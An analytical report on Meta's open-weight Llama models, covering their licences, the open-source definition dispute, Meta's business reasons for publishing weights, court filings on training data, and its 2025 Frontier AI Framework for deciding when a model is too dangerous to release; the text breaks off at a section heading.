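# Meta's open Llama models, its safety framework and its attempt to catch up with closed AI developers

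## What did Meta release, and how open was it?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first in February 2023. It let outsiders download Llama, run it on their own computers and alter it free of charge, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their most capable models on their own servers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this open source and argued that it would make AI safer and spread its benefits. Meta continued the practice through Llama 4 in April 2025, but kept some of its 2026 Muse models closed.

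### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of calculations, and a very large set of numbers used in those calculations. The numbers start out random. During training, the developer's software gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of words, the numbers hold what the model has learned. These numbers are the model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

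The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Users send in text through an app or a paid interface (an API) and receive text back, so the developer can watch for abuse, block an account, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may restrict their use. The model then runs on the user's hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used and has no practical way to withdraw it.

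Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it knows, does or refuses. Developers use the same technique. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes a long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and a second stage, in which it learns to follow instructions and the team adds safety measures such as refusals. The second stage needs far less computing power than the first, so outsiders can redo parts of it.

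### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. The team trained small models on much more text than usual because a small model costs less to run once trained. The 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single graphics processor and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. The largest version performed about as well as the best models in the published literature, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. It fell behind both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and the team suspected this was because the training data included too few books and academic papers.

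Meta gave these weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after the release, on 3 March 2023, someone posted a file-sharing link to the model on the forum 4chan, and copies spread from there, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the chair and ranking member of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They granted that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that they keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" beforehand. They cited a request for a note in which the writer poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote. The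 comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT at length as a consumer product and LLaMA was a raw model for research. However, the senators objected partly to the missing fine-tuning, and after the leak Meta could not add it to the copies in circulation.

Meta dropped its nominal limits on access with the next release, Llama 2, which came out on 18 July 2023 for research and commercial use. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and included chat versions that Meta had fine-tuned for helpfulness and safety. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that the largest model came close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, on MMLU and school mathematics. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, it solved 29.9%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. They acknowledged "a large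 gap" to GPT-4 and to the largest version of Google's PaLM 2.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024 and included a model with 405 billion parameters. Training that model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as training the largest Llama 2 model. It was the first Llama model that Meta could plausibly compare with the best closed models at the time.

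| Largest model | Weights released | MMLU score | Leading closed model in Meta's comparison | Its MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023, to approved researchers | 63.4 | PaLM 540B | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 68.9 | GPT-4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 87.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9 |

Meta's researchers compiled all of these figures, and the models in the table are now outdated. The figures show that the gap to the leading models grew when GPT-4 appeared and then shrank, though how much it shrank depends on the test. The Llama Team reported results for both Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, on fifteen benchmarks, and Llama scored higher on eight. On several of those eight, every strong model already scored above 90%, so a lead meant little. Claude was ahead on harder tests, scoring 59.4% against Llama's 51.1%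 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 77.0% against 73.3% on a more difficult version of MMLU. Llama 3.1 405B beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on fourteen of sixteen benchmarks.

Over this period, Meta was a trailing developer, meaning that its best model was less capable than the leaders' best models at the time. A trailing developer has a particular reason to cut back on safety work. Testing a model for dangers and fixing the problems found can take months, and a delay matters more to a company that is already behind than to a leader, which can use some of its lead to be careful. Even so, Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model it had trained when it released the others in July 2023. Touvron and colleagues explained in a footnote that the team had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, that is, to deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.

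### The licence

From Llama 2 onwards, anyone who downloaded the weights had to accept a licence that Meta had written itself. The best-known term of the Llama 2 licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users to get separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion (Meta, 2023). Users were counted in the calendar month before the model's release, so the term affected only the few companies that were already above the limit in June 2023. A start-up that passed it later would keep its rights to that version. Fortune (2023) interpreted the term as a move to lock out rivals, mentioning TikTok's owner ByteDance, and remarked that it seemed odd given the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement.

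The same licence barred users from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. This mattered to developers, who often train small models on text written by larger ones. A year later, Meta removed the ban but kept the 700-million-user limit. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) showed the removal in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a line-by-line comparison of the two licences.

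Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) sets other conditions. A developer who distributes a model built using Llama must begin the model's name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". Users must follow an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden purposes. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. Meta may also end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model. Meta cannot disable the user's copy remotely, so it relies on the user to comply or on a court to enforce the deletion.

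### Open weights and open source

Programmers had used "open source" in a fairly exact sense for decades, and the Open Source Initiative objected almost at once to Meta's use of the term. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative welcomed the wider access but asked Meta to correct its description of Llama 2. An open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, as Llama 2's user limit does, or exclude fields of use, as its acceptable use policy does. The Initiative did not object to Meta's wish to hold off competitors, only to describing a licence that does so as open source.

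The objection to the use policy is awkward for anyone who cares about safety, because a licence that forbids people to build weapons with a model fails the open-source test on account of that ban. The Initiative defended the rule on the ground that nobody can foresee which uses will turn out well. It pointed out that Meta's bans affected critical infrastructure and controlled substances, both of which have many beneficial uses. It leaves responsible development to other rules, including government regulation. Part of what made Llama less than open source was therefore a safeguard, though only a contractual one, which is unlikely to deter a criminal who already intends to break the law.

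A later post by the Initiative, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, found the same faults in Llama 3. It also made the overly broad claim that the newer terms shut out people in the European Union. The Llama 3.2 licence names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for users in Europe, which would make no sense if none of them could have a licence. The corresponding EU restriction for Llama 4, which a commenter quoted on the Initiative's forum, concerns the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

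All of this concerns the contract. A second difficulty is what has to come with the weights. Open-source software includes its source code, the form in which a programmer would change it, and for some years nobody had agreed what the equivalent was for a trained model. On 28 October 2024 the Initiative published its answer, the Open Source AI Definition. It has four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these real, the developer must provide

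- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Open weights meet only the first requirement. Someone with the weights can run and fine-tune the model but cannot rebuild it or trace a bias to the data that caused it. The Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, lists Llama 2 among the models that failed when volunteers tested the definition. Most of the models that passed came from research groups, such as Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

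Meta disclosed less about its training data as its models improved. The LLaMA paper of February 2023 lists every source and its share of the data, including 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% each from Wikipedia and books. The Llama 2 paper describes its data as "a new mix of publicly available online data". The Llama 3 paper is much longer and gives extensive engineering detail, but it breaks the data down by kind of content (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning) and doesn't list the sources.

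Meta did not accept the Initiative's authority to define the term. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), adding that older definitions do not cover the complexities of current models. Meta's claim has some basis, because experts disagree about the definition. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) criticised the new definition as too lax. He regards the training data as the source code of a neural network, so he thinks a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that a stricter rule would exclude open models in fields like medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data. Llama meets neither standard, and its licence would have failed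 the older software definition too, so "open-weight" is the accurate term. The Linux news site LWN (2024), in *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but judged it more open than many of the alternatives.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of the paperwork it requires for general-purpose AI. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the official guidelines deny this exemption to any model whose licence sets a threshold on active users, as Llama's does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the exemption never covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama, took nearly four times that many. Unless Meta persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong in this case, it must assess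 and reduce the model's risks whatever the licence. For models already on the European market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

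## Why would a developer that is behind give its models away?

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights gives the result to its competitors. Zuckerberg explained why he thought this was good business in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He also made arguments about safety, but much of the letter is about what developers and Meta stood to gain.

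### The letter's business case

Zuckerberg began by comparing AI to operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs. Large technology companies once developed their own closed versions of an operating system called Unix. Linux, an alternative, gained users at first because it was free and programmers could change it. As more of them worked on it, it became more secure and more capable than any closed Unix, and it now runs most cloud servers. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. He acknowledged that Llama 2 had been behind the frontier, but he thought Llama 3 was competitive and expected Llama models to lead the industry from 2025.

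Zuckerberg also worried about depending on rivals. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control, and he complained that Apple charged developers too much and blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He had made the same complaint to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, and asked whether a handful of companies with closed models would soon be "able to tell you what you can build". This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but it doesn't by itself explain why Meta would give the model away, since keeping the weights private would also avoid dependence on rivals.

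The claim about an ecosystem is meant to fill that gap. A model is more useful when other people have written software that runs it efficiently, designed chips with it in mind and connected it to other programs. Zuckerberg argued that nobody else would do this work if Meta were the only company using Llama, and that Llama would end up like one of the closed versions of Unix. He cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes and prices fell. He told Patel that this had saved Meta billions of dollars, and he hoped for similar savings on AI. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply.

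Zuckerberg then gave two reasons why Meta would lose little by giving its models away. The first was that AI development is so competitive that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted this passage, thought this was a good point for "this particular arms race" but expected the race to slow eventually. A lead would then last longer, and a developer would lose more by giving it away. The second reason was that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models. Advertising brought in $131.9 billion in 2023, or 99% of the revenue of Meta's apps, according to the figures in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024).

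The comparison with Linux overstates what Meta gains from outsiders' work. Programmers at many organisations write Linux together, and anyone who distributes an altered version has to publish the altered code, so the project can use their improvements. Meta trains each Llama model alone and at its own expense. The Llama licence lets people keep their changes private, and an outsider's fine-tuned copy does not become part of the next Llama the way a correction to Linux becomes part of its next version. Outsiders can mainly improve the software around the weights and the general knowledge of how to train and run such models. These improvements do bring Meta savings, as Open Compute did.

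### Cheap complements

Companies gave away software for commercial reasons long before Llama. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote the usual explanation in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software. A product's complement is something people usually buy with it, as they buy hotel rooms in Miami with flights there. When the flights get cheaper, more people travel, and the hotels can fill more rooms or charge more. A company therefore gains when its complements become commodities, products so alike that their sellers can compete only on price.

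In one of Spolsky's examples, Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM for the first PCs but kept the licence non-exclusive so that it could sell the same system to every company that copied IBM's machine. Competition among these companies made PCs cheap, and each PC needed an operating system. Spolsky explained IBM's later spending on open-source software in the same way, since IBM had become a consulting business and its clients needed software along with its advice.

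The essayist Gwern describes a more defensive motive in *Laws of Tech*. A company that dominates one layer of an industry can encourage so much competition in a neighbouring layer that no rival monopoly can form there.

Both motives apply to Meta, but the defensive one fits better. Cheap AI helps people and businesses make posts, videos and advertisements, which gives Meta more to show its users and more advertising to sell. But Meta could already run Llama in its own apps at cost. Publishing the weights changes only what everyone else pays for AI, so Meta benefits indirectly. The defensive benefit is more direct, because neither OpenAI nor Google can become the gatekeeper for AI if good models are plentiful. This motive also fits Zuckerberg's complaints about Apple.

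Spolsky also described how Sun Microsystems got the strategy wrong. Sun sold computer hardware, so it made sense for it to promote free software. But it also promoted Java, which lets programs run on anybody's hardware, and so helped to make its own product interchangeable. A company that makes everything around its product cheap still needs something scarce to sell. Meta had its audience, which it put at more than 3.1 billion people a day, and the data they produce. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that Meta published general infrastructure and kept its "specific product implementations proprietary".

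### Two companies with equal models

Whether it makes sense for a company to give its model away depends heavily on how it earns its money. Suppose two companies have equally good models. Adco runs free apps and sells advertising, while Modelco sells access to its model through an API.

Adco uses its model only inside its own apps. The model costs $3 billion a year to run and adds $2 billion a year to advertising profit after that cost. Modelco sells $4 billion of access a year and spends $1.5 billion on computing, which leaves $2.5 billion.

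Suppose Modelco publishes its weights. Cloud companies can now offer the same model, and they undercut one another until customers pay $1.8 billion for access that used to cost $4 billion. Modelco keeps a third of the customers, so it takes in $0.6 billion and spends $0.5 billion on computing. If outsiders make the model cheaper to run, competition forces sellers to pass the saving on to customers.

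Adco has no such sales to lose. If it publishes its model, some rival apps copy its AI features and take 5% of its extra profit. Outsiders also find ways to run the model 10% more cheaply, and Adco keeps that saving because it uses the model itself.

| Invented figures, in billions of dollars a year | Adco | Modelco |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the model while the weights are closed | 2.0 | 2.5 |
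| API profit lost by publishing | 0 | −2.4 |
| Profit lost to apps that copy its features | −0.1 | 0 |
| Saving from outside improvements | +0.3 | 0 |
| Profit from the model after publishing | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Adco's gain would disappear if rival apps took 15% of the extra profit, or if outsiders found no savings. Modelco's loss is much harder to avoid, because it comes from letting other companies sell the same product.

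Adco's decision hurts Modelco even when Modelco has published nothing, because the cloud companies can sell Adco's equally good model and Modelco has to match their price. Suppose instead that Modelco's model were better, and that its customers would together pay an extra $1 billion a year for it. Modelco could then charge $2.8 billion instead of $1.8 billion, keep all its customers and have $1.3 billion left after computing costs.

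### The advantages of being behind

That last case explains why a company's position in the race matters as well as its business. The developer of the best model can charge for its advantage over the best free one, and would give up this premium by publishing the model. A trailing developer has little premium to lose, since customers who will pay for quality already buy from the leader. This may help explain why Mistral, a French start-up without Meta's advertising income, also published weights. Meta was in the best position to do so, because its model was behind and its money came from advertising.

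Publishing models also lowers the price that the leaders can charge for theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic fund part of their research by selling access to their models, so they would be easier to catch if they earned less. Zuckerberg did not list this among his aims.

On Meta's February 2024 earnings call, Zuckerberg named several benefits of releasing the models. Outside developers would find faults in them and make them cheaper to run. If Llama became the industry standard, Meta could more easily build other companies' innovations into its own products. Openness would also help Meta recruit, because researchers like to work on systems that many people use. He added that other open models would be available anyway, so Meta would gain little by withholding its own. A leading developer also wants good staff and outside improvements, but it would lose more sales by giving its models away.

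The hope of setting a standard is the most doubtful of these reasons. When they spoke again in April 2025, Patel told Zuckerberg that a developer who had built a product around a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could easily switch it to Llama 4. Llama's design had changed between versions 3 and 4, so there was no fixed standard to build on. Zuckerberg replied that models reflect the values of the country they come from. That may be a reason to prefer American models, but it does not explain why developers would stay with Llama.

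Patel's objection also exposes a conflict between two parts of the business case, cheap models and loyal developers, and Meta was unlikely to get much of both. If developers can switch easily, a free model quickly lowers the price of the paid ones, but developers will leave Llama as soon as something better appears. If switching is hard, Llama could become a standard, but OpenAI's customers would also be slow to leave. Spolsky saw this reluctance to switch with office software in 2002, when StarOffice was free and people still found it a nuisance to give up Microsoft Office.

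### What the court filings show about the race

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. In January 2025, the court in that case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, unsealed many of Meta's internal messages.

In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, told the researcher Hugo Touvron that "Our goal needs to be GPT-4". He wrote that Meta was about to receive 64,000 graphics processors and had to "learn how to build frontier and win this race". He dismissed Mistral, Meta's main open competitor in the West, as "peanuts". TechCrunch reported these messages in *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI’s GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025), and The Verge's *Inside Meta’s race to beat OpenAI* also quotes the line about the race. So Meta's executives measured themselves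 against the closed developers. None of the quoted messages treats openness as a goal, but this is weak evidence about Meta's motives for releasing weights, because the lawyers for the authors suing Meta were looking for material on copyright.

The most reliable account of Meta's decisions on training data is Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Neither side disputed the facts in it, except where he noted otherwise. Meta's researchers wanted books because they are long, consistent and well written. The company first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the rights Meta needed, some did not reply, and only one proposed a price.

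In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen, an online library of pirated books, to test whether such books improved the model. If they did, Meta planned to license them. In spring 2023, after staff had taken the question to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It gave up on licences after confirming that LibGen held most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers.

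Zuckerberg's role is a little less certain. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports his approval as the authors' allegation, and Chhabria wrote only that the decision followed "escalation" to Zuckerberg. But in an internal email quoted by The Verge, Sony Theakanath, a director of product at Meta, wrote that the generative AI team had received approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after escalation to "MZ".

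In the same email, Theakanath called LibGen "essential" for reaching state-of-the-art scores and reported hearing by word of mouth that OpenAI and Mistral used it too, though neither company had confirmed this. Al-Dahle's message about GPT-4 cannot have prompted the original decision, because Meta had made it months earlier. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Meta may already have felt pressure to match it.

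Theakanath also listed conditions for using LibGen. Staff were to remove files clearly marked as pirated, avoid saying publicly that Meta had used the library, and red-team the models for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The filings are good evidence that Meta took legal risks, and hid them, to keep up, but not that it skipped safety tests, some of which Theakanath was asking for here. Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, but only because the authors had argued their case badly. He thought such copying would be illegal in many circumstances, and left open whether Meta had also illegally shared the books while downloading them.

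Another filing, unredacted in March 2025, revealed that companies that host Llama for their customers pay Meta a share of the revenue, according to TechCrunch's *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025). The filing does not name the hosts. Zuckerberg had described the arrangement openly in April 2024, three months before he wrote the letter it seems to contradict. He told Patel that Meta had such deals with nearly all the major cloud companies, and that the licence's 700-million-user limit was meant to make large companies negotiate before reselling Llama, not to stop them from using it. He did not know whether the income would be significant.

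The letter's claim that selling access "isn't our business model" was therefore a fair description of where Meta's money came from, though it left out that Meta earned something from access. The claim became less accurate in April 2025, when Meta previewed its own API for Llama at a developer conference (Huang, 2025, *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*).

Judge Chhabria concluded that Meta had "ultimately developed" Llama "for commercial reasons". He cited Meta's estimate that generative AI would bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years, of which it expected only $2 to $3 billion in 2025. At one point he attributes the ten-year total to Llama alone, but his fuller description shows that it covers all of Meta's revenue from generative AI.

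### When would Meta stop?

Sceptics said at the time that Meta was giving its models away because it was behind. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), published three days after the letter, reports the view that Meta hoped to "blow open the field" by giving a powerful model away. If the sceptics were right, Meta would close its models once it had caught up, or once it could earn more from closed models.

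Zuckerberg knew of this suspicion and rejected it. He told Patel that investors thought Meta was releasing its models openly only for a while before making them proprietary, and he compared these investors to the Romans before Augustus, who could imagine peace only as a gap between wars. But he did not promise in that interview to keep releasing everything. When Patel asked whether Meta would publish a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he answered, "As long as it's helping us". He said it might stop helping if the model itself became the product, because publishing it would then be "commoditizing yourself", but he did not think Meta had reached that point.

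This fits the Adco example. Suppose Adco launches a paid assistant that earns $3 billion a year. Other companies could now use its published weights to sell the same assistant for less, so a release that used to gain Adco $0.2 billion might cost it most of the $3 billion. In April 2025 Zuckerberg told Patel that he expected Meta to offer a paid premium service alongside its free one. Such a service would give Meta more reason to close its models. Zuckerberg also warned that other companies might publish models only while Meta forced them to, and cited Android as a system that had started open and become "more and more closed".

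Three months later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, connected the change with Meta's plans to make money from AI and noted that the company felt it was falling behind. This sense of being behind counts against the idea that Meta would close its models after catching up, but not against the idea that it would close them when closed models made more money. He has since argued for openness again, in an essay covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

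Safety had been a condition of release from the start. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it no longer seemed responsible. The test, he said, was whether Meta could mitigate the harm. He did not say which abilities he meant. Patel wanted Meta to write down in advance what would stop a release, as other developers had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" on existential risks, but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence. Meta published such a document ten months later.

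## What did the February 2025 Frontier AI Framework commit Meta to?

On 3 February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to finish developing. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out certain cyberattacks or build chemical or biological weapons. It also promised to stop developing a model that would make one of these attacks possible, if it found no way to reduce the risk. This was a concession from a company that had spent two years arguing that openness made AI safer. However, Meta judged each model against existing tools and models, and a developer that is behind its competitors can usually pass that test.

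### The promise in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, a month after Patel had pressed Zuckerberg for such a document, Meta agreed to write one. The British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul that day, and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed a set of voluntary commitments. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quoted Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs. He mentioned Llama 3 and the safety tools Meta had published for developers and called "democratizing access" to AI essential, but did not mention thresholds.

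Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to

- define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and give specific examples;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so;
- explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders played in its assessments.

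The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company could later change its approach if it publicly gave its reasons.

Twelve of the companies had published a policy by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral among six companies that had made the commitment but published nothing, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. On paper, Meta therefore went further than the other companies best known for open models.

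### From catastrophe to test

In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta (2025) set its thresholds by working backwards from the disasters it wanted to prevent. It called these catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity that could result directly from access to a frontier model. Many other developers define their thresholds by capability, such as a given level of skill in biology.

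The framework covers six outcomes. For each one, Meta's staff map the routes by which someone might cause it, consulting outside experts where they think it necessary. They then choose a threat scenario, which is an essential part of a route that they can simulate. Finally, they list the enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need to enable someone to carry out the scenario.

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
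|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a well-protected company network | A model steals a company's key secrets or holds it to ransom with no human help, quickly or far below the black-market price | Solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional |
| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take human experts a month or more | Finding and exploiting flaws in real, complex code |
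| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from long-running scams | A model runs a scam from first contact to moving the money, far below the black-market price | Planning and completing long tasks with web tools |
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups become able to carry out complex scientific and laboratory work | Graduate-level science, explained for non-experts |
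| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group can produce such a weapon, or improve a lesser one to match it | PhD-level skill in the relevant speciality |
| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | A group with extensive resources works meaningfully faster | PhD-level skill and the use of biological design tools |

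Meta left out the detailed steps of each scenario because it was still weighing transparency against security. It did publish the four criteria a risk had to meet to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal route to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, with that level of skill or for that cost, using existing tools.
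- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the impact is immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Stelling and colleagues credit Meta and OpenAI with publishing criteria like these, but point out that neither company explained why the risks it left out did not meet them. Cyber 3, one of the risks Meta included, fits the criteria awkwardly. Criminals already run long scams, so the risk is "net new" only because Meta counted a sharp fall in cost as something new. Fraud also does its damage gradually, and banks and police can often limit it. Zuckerberg had told Patel that fraud was one of the harms Meta was concentrating on, which may be why Meta included it.

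*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, supports thresholds based on outcomes because they link a model to the harm it might eventually do. A model with PhD-level knowledge of biology is useful to doctors as well as terrorists, and its exam results alone are weak evidence of whether a terrorist could succeed with it. The drawback is that Meta tests only for disasters its staff have thought of. It promised regular workshops to look for others, and Stelling and colleagues gave it one of the highest marks in the industry for this.

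### How a model reaches a decision

Meta described a process that begins before training and ends with a decision by senior staff.

1. Staff describe the planned model and choose a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and elsewhere. They use these to track the new model's progress and to decide which tests it needs. If they expect it to go well beyond the frontier, they also look for new threats in advance.
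2. They test an early version for the enabling capabilities. If it is too weak to carry anyone through a scenario, training continues.
3. If it is strong enough, they test whether it would actually enable the scenario. This may involve red-teaming or an uplift study, an experiment in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without.
4. They add safeguards. Meta's examples are fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking people or countries under sanctions, and releasing a model in stages. Filters and blocks of this kind work only while Meta runs the model itself.
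5. A leadership team considers the risk that remains. It can ask for more tests, ask for more safeguards, or approve the release.

Two details of the testing are sensible. Staff are supposed to test the model with the extra software an attacker might add, so that they don't underestimate what the model can do. They also take the planned release into account, which should mean stricter tests if Meta intends to publish the weights.

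Other parts of the framework left Meta a lot of discretion. Meta did not commit to a fixed set of tests, arguing that the science was young and the right tests would change. It said it would "typically" repeat its evaluations near the end of training, and METR does not count it among the nine companies whose policies specify when or how often they test. Meta also promised to test its safeguards with adversarial prompts and similar attacks, but only for models it was not considering for external release. Models with published weights need this testing more, because outsiders who download them have unlimited time to attack their safeguards.

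### Critical, high and moderate

The results put a model at one of three levels.

| Level | Test | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stops development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Does not release the model; adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team |
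| Moderate | The model does not give significant uplift | Releases the model, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

The two upper levels also call for protection against hacking and theft. For critical models, Meta promised this only as far as it was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so cost could limit the protection of any models in the most dangerous category.

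The framework's high and critical levels are hard to tell apart. Suppose a small group cannot complete a piece of laboratory work alone but can with a model's help. The model has greatly improved the group's performance, which is uplift, and has also enabled the group to do the work. Meta's definition of uplift covers better performance on the "key capabilities or tasks" that an attack requires, not only greater speed. The distinction matters for development, because Meta may go on developing a high model but must stop developing a critical one. It matters less for release, which Meta ruled out at both levels.

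The phrase "proposed deployment context" makes the order to stop development even less likely to apply. If Meta found that it could not safely publish a model's weights, it could propose to offer the model through an API or use it only internally. If that made the risk manageable, the model would no longer count as critical. This would often be a good result, since keeping the weights private is a substantial safeguard. But it means Meta would stop development only if it could find no acceptable use for the model.

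#### Moving a critical model down

Meta said it would first pause development of a model that appeared to pose a critical risk and add what safeguards it could. Staff would then look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If they found any, they would add them to the framework as new scenarios and repeat the assessment, which could lower the model's rating to high. Otherwise, development would stay paused until they had adequate safeguards.

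Suppose a model would let a small group do the laboratory work for a weapon. Meta's staff examine the other steps needed and conclude that the group still couldn't obtain the materials. They add obtaining the materials as a scenario and find that the model is little help with it, so they reclassify the model as high risk and work on it resumes.

This is partly reasonable, because a catastrophe requires a whole chain of steps, and a model that removes one obstacle has not removed the others. Meta also could not release the model at this point, because a model rated high risk has to stay inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. But Meta would be changing the test after seeing the result, when it had already spent heavily on the model and was eager to continue. It did not promise that anyone outside the company would confirm the new barrier was real. The barrier could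 also disappear if the materials later became easy to obtain. The model would then already have the dangerous skill, and Meta would have trained it further in the meantime.

#### No number for uplift

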